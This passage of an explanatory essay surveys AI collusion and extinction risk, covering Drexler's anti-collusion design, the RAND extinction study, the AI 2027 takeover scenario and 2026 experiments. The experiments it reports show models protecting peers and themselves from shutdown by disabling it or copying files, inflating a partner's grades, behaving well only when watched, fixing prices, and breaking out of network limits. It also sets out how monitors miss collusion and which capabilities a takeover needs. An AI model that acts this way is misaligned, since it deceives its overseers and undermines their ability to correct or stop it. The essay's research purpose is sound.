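Similarity between copies also helps developers. If every copy behaves alike, they can put one in a mock conspiracy and learn what the others would do. But the test's reliability depends on how realistic the mock conspiracy is, and a model that recognised it was being tested might behave differently.

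### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that people can choose whether the conditions for collusion exist. He made the argument in a 2019 report and again in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* in 2022. A later version is Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). His target is the belief that highly capable AI systems will always band together against people, which would make it pointless to use some of them to check the others. He lists conditions that help or hinder collusion:

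| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are few | There are many |
| Members that refuse | The plot works without them | One refusal ruins the plot |
| Similarity | They share histories and objectives | Their histories differ and their objectives clash |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Information flows through a few limited channels |
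| Decisions | They repeat, and others can see them | Each system decides once, mostly unseen |
| Knowledge of the situation | All the systems share it | They do not |

Drexler proposes to build the right-hand column into the way AI does large jobs. Several systems would compete to propose plans, and others would look for faults in them. People would choose a plan with advice from competing AI systems, specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, and further systems would monitor the budget and the results. Each system would see only what its task required and would remember nothing from one problem to the next. A deceptive plan would have to get past every critic. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares a similar idea to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company and asks the candidates to criticise one another, so that only basic facts remain to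 be checked.

Having many systems protects people only if the second condition also holds. If a few hundred agents could do what 1,200 were planning, an agent that declined to take part would make no difference unless it also warned somebody.

Drexler's opponents answer that sufficiently capable systems would understand this arrangement and get around it. If twenty of them could all do better by cooperating than by informing on one another, each could predict what the others would do and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. They might not need to communicate to do this, because systems trained on much the same text would already know a lot about one another. People could not easily offer them a better deal, because people cannot predict the systems well enough to be reliable partners. Hammond and colleagues mention theoretical work in which programs come to trust one another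 by reading each other's code, but the idea had not been put to practical use by early 2025.

Systems with different goals could still cooperate against people. Suppose two systems each have the goal of controlling the world's resources, which is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. If they inform on each other, people switch both off, and each gets 0. If they defeat people together and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 1/2, so they have a reason to cooperate. They would have no such reason if each one's gain were exactly the other's loss, but nobody knows how to train two models to have exactly opposed goals. Designers could instead change the incentives, for example by rewarding the first system to report a plot. That would work only if the system preferred the reward to a 50% chance of control and expected people to deliver it.

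The coin toss is an incentive only for systems with goals about who controls the future, and Drexler wants to avoid building such systems. A program that judges one answer at a time and keeps no memory of it has nothing to gain from a conspiracy. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI can be capable enough to do the work without lasting goals of its own. Drexler needs only one workable arrangement to refute the claim that collusion is inevitable, so a badly designed group that colludes does not prove him wrong.

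Drexler's argument is weaker on what people will build. He says that the conditions favouring collusion are "unnecessary and often undesirable", but the engineers in Barcelona found several of them useful. Their agents worked towards one goal, could see each other's actions and left notes that any of them could read. Edwards-Alexander is now building a tool, Talwrn, to give agents such a channel. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many of the world's agents. In early 2025 they found very little research on whether schemes in which AI systems check one another can withstand collusion. Drexler accepts that incompetent or malicious people may build dangerous systems, and he concludes that the world needs defences that would work even if they do.

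### What cartel law can teach

Governments have long experience of breaking up conspiracies. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines five kinds of measure, some of which suit machines better than others: punishment, rewards for informers, monitoring, market rules that make collusion difficult, and independent oversight.

Rewards for informers turn members of a conspiracy against one another. In 2016 the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers 2.93 billion euros, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion. An overseer could similarly reward the first agent to report a plot. One proposal for pricing software would guarantee the income of the first program to cut its prices if the others tried to punish it. If every program expected this, they would all return to normal competition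 and nobody would have to pay out.

However, rewarding the first agent to confess works only if the agents want different things. Copies that share a single aim have no reason to betray it for a reward that only one of them receives. Agents might also file false reports, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. An agent that came to collude through trial and error might have no representation of a plot to report.

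Punishment has a similar weakness. A ban or a bad reputation works only if the offender keeps its identity, and a developer can replace a banned agent with a slightly altered copy that has a clean record. Penalties can still be effective while a program is learning. In one simulation, pricing programs colluded less as the penalty for high prices rose.

Monitoring and market rules are more promising because they do not depend on the agents having anything to lose. A company can record all its agents' messages and actions. It can also rerun an episode without one agent or communication channel to see whether the coordination continues. Competition authorities cannot do this with human cartels. Market rules can limit what agents learn about one another, as sealed bids do in an auction. New competitors also help. France's three mobile operators all avoided offering cheap tariffs until a fourth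 company entered the market in 2012. The equivalent for AI would be to keep adding agents from different developers.

Restricting communication between agents also makes them less effective at legitimate work. Monitoring can wrongly flag agents as colluding when they behave alike because they had similar training. It can also miss real collusion, since agents might send signals through the timing of their actions or, as models have done in laboratory tests, hide messages in ordinary text.

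Tomašev and colleagues would combine many such measures in a controlled market, separated from the open internet. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and would put down a deposit before taking on risky tasks, and activity would halt automatically if it suddenly surged. They admit that agents could overwhelm human checkers with the volume of their activity. The scheme also covers only agents inside the market, so it would do little about a rogue deployment on unmonitored computers.

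### Machines against machines

Agents with different goals might also fight one another. Human wars often start because each side is unsure of the other's strength or cannot trust its promises. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI systems might be able to make promises they cannot break, which would help with trust, but the same ability would let them make threats they cannot withdraw. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to ensure a nuclear strike if its leaders were incapacitated. Such a threat deters an enemy because it is so hard to call off, but for the same reason a false alarm is extremely dangerous.

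Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that several advanced AI systems could fail to reach a bargain, with disastrous results, even if each did what its owners wanted. Systems that faithfully served governments hostile to each other could fight for the same reasons the governments would.

Rivalry among machines could protect people from a takeover, because a system that expected to lose if another won would have a reason to expose that system or side with people. But rivalry could also lead to a war between machines, with people as bystanders, over power stations and computers that people need too. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024) considers a wider range of harmful competition, including economic competition, which requires no fighting or plotting. It notes that there is no known case of such competition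 causing damage on the scale of extinction, and that AI might also make some conflicts less likely, for instance by giving rivals better information about who is ahead in an arms race.

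## Could machines overpower and kill everyone?

To cause human extinction, machines that shared a dangerous goal and could act on it together would still have to defeat more than eight billion people and leave nobody alive. No experiment can test either step, so the evidence comes from scenario analysis, in which researchers describe a possible course of events in detail and look for points where it would fail. This can show what an AI would need and what obstacles it would face, but not how likely extinction is.

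### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The most direct attempt to answer this question is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, wrote it with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. All three began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", then looked for one that would prove them wrong. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count disasters that left survivors.

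RAND researchers examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their findings on each.

The team saw three ways an AI might start a nuclear war. A government could give it a role in launch decisions, it could deceive the officials who make those decisions, or it could break into the systems that carry them out. But even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all, there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

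The team found disease harder to dismiss. It thought engineered pathogens could perhaps kill nearly everyone they reached, but some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger. An AI would have to find those people and kill them in some other way. The team could neither determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and said it might falsify their hypothesis. They were also unsure what AI would contribute, because people could release the gases without it.

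These findings are less reassuring than the sceptical tone of Vermeer's article suggests. The team ruled out one method, reached no conclusion about another, and found that a third would work if someone could carry it out unnoticed.

In any of these scenarios, they concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
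- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover what it is doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing, but that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the worst greenhouse gases and watching for new diseases. These measures would all help against a catastrophe, whether or not AI caused it.

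The team also concluded that extinction would not be plausible unless somebody or something intended it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect people to die as a side effect of a machine's other projects, would disagree. RAND's reasoning about the greenhouse gases assumes that an AI would have to hide what it was making from people who could stop it, which it could only do deliberately. If people could no longer stop it, it would not need to hide, and its factories might overheat the planet or take over the farmland without the AI or anyone else intending extinction. So the finding is sound, but it applies only while people can still intervene.

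### The last survivors

Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. The world has about 8.2 billion people, and even an extremely deadly catastrophe would leave many of them alive:

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If so, humanity might survive a catastrophe that killed all but one person in a million, provided enough of the survivors could find one another.

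The last people would also be the hardest to kill. Most people live in or near towns and depend on trade and travel, so anything that spreads through trade and travel would reach them quickly. The survivors would be on remote islands, at polar stations, on submarines or in bunkers, and many would know they were in danger. An attacker would need a different method to kill them, and the first attack would have wrecked much of the transport and communications it might use.

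RAND acknowledges two weaknesses in this argument. An attacker could combine several methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone. A small surviving population without a functioning society would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction might come later, from another cause. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humanity had they happened today. But such events are rare, and the survivors might have many generations to recover.

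### Who would keep the machines running?

Of RAND's four requirements, running without people is probably the furthest from being met. AI models run on chips in data centres, and people do nearly all of the physical work needed to maintain them. They operate power stations, repair the grid and replace failed parts. Replacement chips come from a small number of factories that rely on specialised suppliers in many countries. RAND concluded that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down.

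An attempt to kill everyone would therefore tend to defeat itself. The AI would have to keep working after the first wave of deaths to reach isolated survivors, and by then the power would be failing. Butler's point about dependence suggests that a machine with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to keep people alive, but mainly those whose work it needs and those who feed and support them. A machine whose only aim was to kill might not need to survive afterwards, but it would still have to keep running until everyone was dead.

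This protection disappears if robots can do the work. They would not have to replace the whole economy, since machines need no farms, schools or hospitals. A stock of spare parts might keep a few data centres going for years, but eventually the robots would have to mine and refine materials, generate power, and make both chips and more robots. Nobody has automated the whole chain from the mine to the finished chip.

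People may build much of this themselves for ordinary commercial reasons. A separate RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It also says that robots are likely to bring more benefit than risk in most settings, and that existing safety practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly.

### A takeover with people's help

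The main reply to RAND is that an AI could take power long before it could kill everyone. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) gives the example of the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, by its count. An AI might similarly need only to demonstrate what it could do. It could also hire people with stolen money or persuade them to help. Once in control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else, including killing everyone.

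The example is better evidence for takeover than for extinction. Germany had an army to enforce the surrender, whereas software would need people or robots. During the occupation, the Germans murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, with the help of Dutch police and officials, but kept most of the population at work. Controlling the country made it far easier for them to kill the people they wanted to kill, but didn't give them a reason to kill everyone.

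The Observatory also objects that RAND considered only three methods, when a superintelligence might think of others. A reader replied that the obvious way to refute the study would be to name another method. The Observatory holds that nobody can predict the plans of something much cleverer than they are. If that is true, no analysis of any particular method could count against the fear, and the Observatory itself calls this an "inherently frustrating" feature of the subject.

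The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes such a takeover in detail. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, the leading company carries on despite warning signs and everyone dies. In the other, the company slows down and its AI appears to stay on people's side.

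The race ending begins inside a fictional AI company, whose models automate AI research in 2027 and soon surpass people at every intellectual task. The models have acquired goals of their own. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, because that happens constantly in their work, but the group tries to preserve itself and gain influence. It can gain power without force because the United States and China, each afraid that the other will get ahead, let AI run more of their affairs and build robots and factories. Those robots then build more robots. The AI easily persuades people to deploy it widely because, in the words of the AI Futures Project, "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways".

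In *AI 2027*, people still approve some decisions by 2030 but have little real power. A treaty commits the United States and China to AI systems with agreed goals, but the systems on each side have deceived the treaty's negotiators. In the closing pages, the AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels until it finds people "too much of an impediment". It then kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

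The scenario includes all four of RAND's requirements. People first build the robots and hand over control, which solves the maintenance problem, and the AIs kill people last. In AXRP's episode *50* (2026), a podcast interview about the scenario, Lifland explained that the AIs are "not in a rush" and wait until they are almost certain that they can survive on their own.

Waiting is also risky for the AI. For several years, its goals would have to stay fixed through repeated upgrades without anyone discovering them and managing to act on the discovery. The last step is the least well supported, because it requires an AI that already controls everything to be almost completely indifferent to human lives. Lifland thinks the bad outcome is overdetermined once misaligned AIs run everything, but he puts the chance of the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%, because a machine's exact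 goals are hard to predict.

The AI Futures Project has mainly revised its dates. It chose 2027 for the scenario because that was its single most likely year for AI that matches people at all intellectual work, but even then it thought a later date more likely than not. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. In the scenario, a similar milestone arrives in March 2027. These revisions concern how soon AI can do research and programming, not whether robots could build an independent industrial base within two or three years of that.

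### Intelligence, power and slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is most relevant to the speed of that build-up. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the world greatly but over decades. In a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology* (2025), they complain that both hopeful and fearful visions of AI treat it as "akin to a separate species".

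Sceptics distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. Power also depends on money, equipment, legal authority and other people's cooperation. An AI that designed a better factory would still need land, permits, materials and funding to build it. Organisations usually give a system control over something important only after it has proved reliable at something less important, so people should have chances to notice an untrustworthy one.

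They also distinguish between inventing a technology, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt those products. In Narayanan's example, language models are the invention, a code editor that uses one is a product, and individuals who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. In fields where mistakes can be dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulations change slowly. If they are right, the robot economy of *AI 2027* would take far longer to build than it does in the story.

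Critics answer that people are adopting AI unusually fast. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and Americans had taken up AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. But asking a chatbot for advice is very different from letting AI run a power station. In older American figures from the same report, reported use was 18% in the information sector and 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Adoption has grown since, but an independent industrial base would depend most on sectors where people work with physical things.

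Competition could make institutions less cautious. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may cut safeguards that are costly or slow to develop, and the governments in *AI 2027* deploy AI quickly because they fear losing to each other. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects more broadly that superintelligence would change too much for earlier technologies to be a useful guide. It also suggests that people like Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly because they want it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

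Slow adoption does not protect anyone from an attacker, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute). A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers does not have to wait for the hospital to adopt it. Agents that break in on their own would not have to wait either, and some people fear a swarm could seize much of the internet this way. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about adoption therefore counts much more against the slow handover in *AI 2027* than against a sudden breach.

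### Defences in layers

The sequel replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI is changing the economy slowly but thinks its dangers are different. He argues that new abilities can surprise even the companies that develop AI, so governments may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan think such restrictions would either fail or have to become ever harsher. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because these need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Programs that find software flaws have outperformed unaided human experts for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these programs than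 attackers did because they had better access to their own systems. Governments can help prevent biological attacks by controlling access to dangerous materials, whether or not the attackers use AI.

They do not expect this to be painless. They admit that the American government is bad at the patient work that resilience requires, and schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. They are writing about people who misuse AI, but many of the same measures would also hinder AI agents acting on their own, since fixing a flaw keeps out both. However, defenders increasingly depend on AI too, and they would lose much of their advantage if the agents guarding a system colluded with those attacking it.

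Layered defences work best when the layers are very different from one another and somebody investigates the failures. Suppose an agent must get past four layers, each of which stops nine attempts in ten. If the layers fail independently, only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. A swarm that made 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, but on average it would first fail thousands of times, and each failure could alert somebody. If any trick that beat one layer also beat the other three, one attempt in ten would succeed, and people might get no warning.

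### What AI systems could do in 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues assessed how close AI systems were to escaping control, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They counted a case as loss of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They concluded that systems at the time showed early signs of the necessary abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

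AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, but they failed on longer ones, lost track of their progress and often couldn't cope with unexpected obstacles. In one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own files to new servers. But models could not reliably do other things they would need to do to copy themselves in the real world, such as pass the identity checks required to rent computers. A system would also have to combine many such abilities over a long period while people tried to stop it.

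The finding about long tasks was soon out of date. Bengio and colleagues noted that the length of tasks that agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and by the end of 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Experts already disagreed about the danger in February. Some thought AI would never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others considered extinction plausible.

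Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio co-chairs the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts. He said in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together outside a laboratory.

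People stopped the agents, so the incident does not meet the February report's definition of loss of control. But the panel warns that this does not guarantee people could stop more capable agents, especially once those agents understand the safeguards and can plan around them. Its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

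Better tests might narrow the uncertainty. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, scored the available tests by how well they measure what they are meant to measure. It found emerging evidence of strategic deception and reward hacking, but the evidence that models understand their own situation was highly contested. It rated the evidence for loss-of-control scenarios as weak overall, and attributed this to immature tests rather than to any sign that the risk is low.

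## Experiments on groups of AI models

To learn how groups of existing models behave, researchers have put them together in games, simulated businesses and shared software projects and recorded the results. Bad behaviour in such a test can have an innocent explanation. A model may be playing the part that a dramatic scenario suggests, responding to pressure in its instructions, or repeating what people do in its training texts. Researchers can check some of these explanations by changing one thing, such as replacing an AI colleague with a human one, and running the test again.

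### Agreeing without a leader

A group of models can settle on a convention with nobody in charge. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) showed this with the naming game, which researchers had already tried on people. *Science Advances* published the study in 2025.

In each round of the game, a program picks two agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent sees the same ten letters in a random order and names one before seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent then sees what the other chose and keeps a record of its last five rounds. Its instructions are to collect as many points as it can, with no mention that it belongs to a group.

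At first, most pairs choose different letters. Then one letter becomes more common, and soon every agent uses it. Three of the four models tested reached agreement by the fifteenth round of play across the group, while the oldest, Meta's Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

Groups also developed preferences that their members lacked. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory of earlier rounds split almost evenly between Q and M. By their third round, the agents chose M about 56% of the time, because they reacted differently to the same history when the two letters swapped places. A developer who tested only single agents on their first choice would have missed this preference.

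Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always named the rival letter. In one case, a single such agent overturned an established convention in a group of 48. Groups of Llama 2 agents needed as many as 67% of their members, a majority, to do this before the convention changed. In a similar experiment with people, 25% of the group was enough.

A simple mathematical model of agents that remember names and reuse the successful ones produces much the same pattern, so none of this requires scheming. The game rewards agreement, the letters have no meaning, and the researchers programmed the stubborn minority. They also shuffled the letters, which rules out agents just picking the first on the list. The models' own preferences explain some results, since groups choosing from the whole alphabet settled on A, which nearly every agent preferred from the start. But groups also formed conventions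 when their members had no such preference.

The experiment therefore supports a mild form of the extinction claim's first step, that models need only repeated contact and a small reward to coordinate without anyone directing them. The finding about minorities could support either side of the argument, because a supervisor could place committed agents in a group as easily as an attacker could.

### Protecting another model

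In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model will disobey people to save another model. This is closer to what people fear from self-organising machines than agreeing on a letter, which is harmless.

The scenarios take place in a fictional AI company. A model gets a routine job, such as marking another model's answers or clearing files from a server that is about to close. If it does the job properly, the other model will be shut down or deleted. Company records describe how well the two have worked together, with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good partner, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. The model has no instructions to protect its partner.

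All eight models sometimes did so anyway. They inflated the partner's marks, disabled the shutdown, copied the partner's files to another server, or behaved properly only when they expected people to be watching. Their habits differed, as shown by the accounts in Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Dietrich (2026), in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, and Gizmodo's *LLMs Will Protect Each Other if Threatened, Study Finds*:

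| Model | Main behaviour towards a partner |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | Disabled a good partner's shutdown in 99.7% of runs |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Copied a good partner's files in up to 97% of runs and disabled shutdowns in up to 95% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Inflated marks and disabled shutdowns at moderate rates, but did not copy files |
| GLM 4.7 (Z.ai) | Mostly inflated marks |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | Often refused the job openly, calling the shutdown unethical |

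Models protected bad partners much less often, but they still did so sometimes. A partner's presence also made some models more likely to protect themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of runs when it knew of a partner and in 1% when it did not. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (Yang) reports a similar effect with a different set of models. GPT-4o's rate rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%.

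A sceptic can fairly object that the scenario encourages the model to protect its colleague. A trusted colleague faces deletion, the records emphasise their friendship, and the company is called OpenBrain, like the one in *AI 2027*. Google DeepMind had found that models in earlier experiments tried to save themselves largely because their instructions stressed the importance of their goal, and almost never did so without those instructions. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's instructions did not do this. Her team also ran the file-copying scenarios in two programs that companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the files frequently. These tests used more realistic software but did not change the story.

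The most informative control comes from an independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, which covered five of the models, with at least 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and kind of partner. In most scenarios the models again did more for partners they had worked well with, but the rates were less stable. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within ten percentage points of the original figures, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers had also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, so its 99.7% rate is a poor guide to how it generally behaves.

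The replication team then replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the team found no significant difference between the protection given to people and to AI systems. This counts against loyalty between machines, which would be the most worrying explanation in terms of extinction risk. It fits better with role-play, or with models overapplying safety training that taught them to avoid harm. Song says her team does not know the cause.

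Greater ability does not consistently make the behaviour more common either. Within Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally showed more of it than larger ones. Gemini 3 Flash protected its partner more often when it reasoned for longer before acting, while GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 did so less often.

A model that protects other models is a bad inspector even if its reasons are harmless. Drexler's proposal to have AI systems check one another depends on those systems reporting what they find. Dietrich suggests hiding from each system which model produced the work it judges. That would remove one cue, but he had not yet tested whether it reduces the problem.

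### Price-fixing and betrayal

Models also cooperate against other people's interests when doing so is profitable. In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating by email. In the Arena version, several models compete at the same location.

In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a cartel in the Arena. According to Claude World's summary, *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.6 persuaded all three rivals, run by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. But it also steered them towards expensive suppliers, and sold goods to GPT-5.2 at mark-ups of 22% to 75% when GPT-5.2 ran short of stock.

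The instructions encouraged this behaviour, since they were to "do whatever it takes" to maximise the model's bank balance and included no ethical rules. Opus 4.6 also wrote of "in-game time", which suggests that it knew the business was not real. A model that acts ruthlessly in a game may still act decently in a real business.

Later tests show that the setting does not force models to collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 started every cartel, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 always declined. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Even if the two models were equally prone to collusion, so few runs would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

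The models' knowledge that they are in a simulation explains some of their behaviour. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model considers whether price coordination could get it reported, decides that the simulation allows it, and goes ahead. On another occasion it declines because it thinks collusion is probably against the rules. The simulation is a weaker excuse for Fable 5, which calls price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considers proposing a price agreement because it could pass as "market stabilization".

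The cartels were also fragile. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report on a later test in which every model paid $1.50 for a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody should sell for less than $2.15, and when its rivals agreed, it cut its price to $2.14. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so Sol gave up a cent a bottle for a chance to take nearly all the sales. The same temptation breaks up human cartels. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi.

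Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simpler pricing game in which three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. As with the software at German petrol stations, preventing secret conversations did not stop prices from being coordinated.

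Models could have learned to fix prices from people, since economics textbooks explain why a price war hurts every seller. Where the behaviour came from makes little difference to customers, but it affects what the tests imply about extinction, because agents that fix prices to increase their own profits no longer share a purpose once betraying each other is more profitable.

### A private channel inside a team

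Companies often put agents on one team with one goal, unlike vending-machine owners, who are rivals. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied whether some members of such a team would start working for themselves. The agents were given joint tasks such as arranging hospital transfers, sharing out software jobs or scheduling meetings. They first discussed the work, and then each chose an action.

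In the control runs, all the agents used one public channel. In the test runs, two of them also had a private channel, but nobody told them to use it against the others. For comparison, the pair was instructed in another set of runs to maximise its joint reward.

Nakamura and colleagues measured collusion in two ways. They calculated how much each agent lost compared with the best action open to it, then checked whether the private channel had improved the pair's position relative to its teammates. They also had GPT-5.4 read the messages and score them for collusion from 0 to 5. The results for 19 models were:

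| Change compared with the control runs | No instruction to collude | Instructed to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| The pair gained an advantage | 11 models | 15 models |
| The collusion score rose by at least 1 | 2 models | 15 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without being told to. The count of 11 is weak evidence for this, because it includes any increase in advantage, however small. If the private channel made no difference, each model would be about as likely to show a rise as a fall, and 11 or more of the 19 would show a rise about one time in three. The chance of 15 or more would be about one in 100. So the effect of telling agents to collude is much clearer than the effect of giving them the opportunity.

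Some of the private cooperation also looks innocent. In one message, an agent suggests to another that they choose different tasks to avoid duplicating work, which is what a manager would want. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra communication channel.

Agents also engaged in "collusion on paper", in which they planned to collude but often chose actions that did not carry out the plan. In other cases, the pair gained an advantage even though its messages looked harmless. A monitor that reads only the messages would therefore raise some false alarms and miss some real problems.

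When the researchers did instruct agents to collude, the agents' success depended heavily on what they controlled. In the hospital task, groups that included the agent in charge of shared resources succeeded more reliably than groups made up only of departments. Attempts to persuade the rest of the team sometimes backfired because the colluding agents all went for the same attractive task and got in each other's way. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims both reduced collusion significantly.

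### Larger groups and copies at war

A takeover by a swarm would need far more than two agents to work together. Anthropic tested groups of 10 to 80 agents by asking them to build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. Each agent had its own computer, and the group shared a forum and a store of code. Anthropic tried five of its models with three sets of instructions. The first simply told the agents to form teams, the second specified the types of team, and the third put one agent in charge as chief executive.

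The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes ended up in the finished code. The decline was steep for the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but completed few of them, often because one agent's changes conflicted with another's. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Sonnet 5, the newest of the five, was the only model whose agents worked on the same files and completed most of their changes.

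These results bear on whether copies of one model would act as a single party. The agents behaved alike. In one group of 30, 18 independently chose the same name for their version of the project. But when agents played repeated rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by cheating but all do better by cooperating, they settled on the same strategy and then all cheated at the same time, which lowered their rewards, even though they could send messages throughout. Supporters of superrationality would have expected such similar agents to cooperate.

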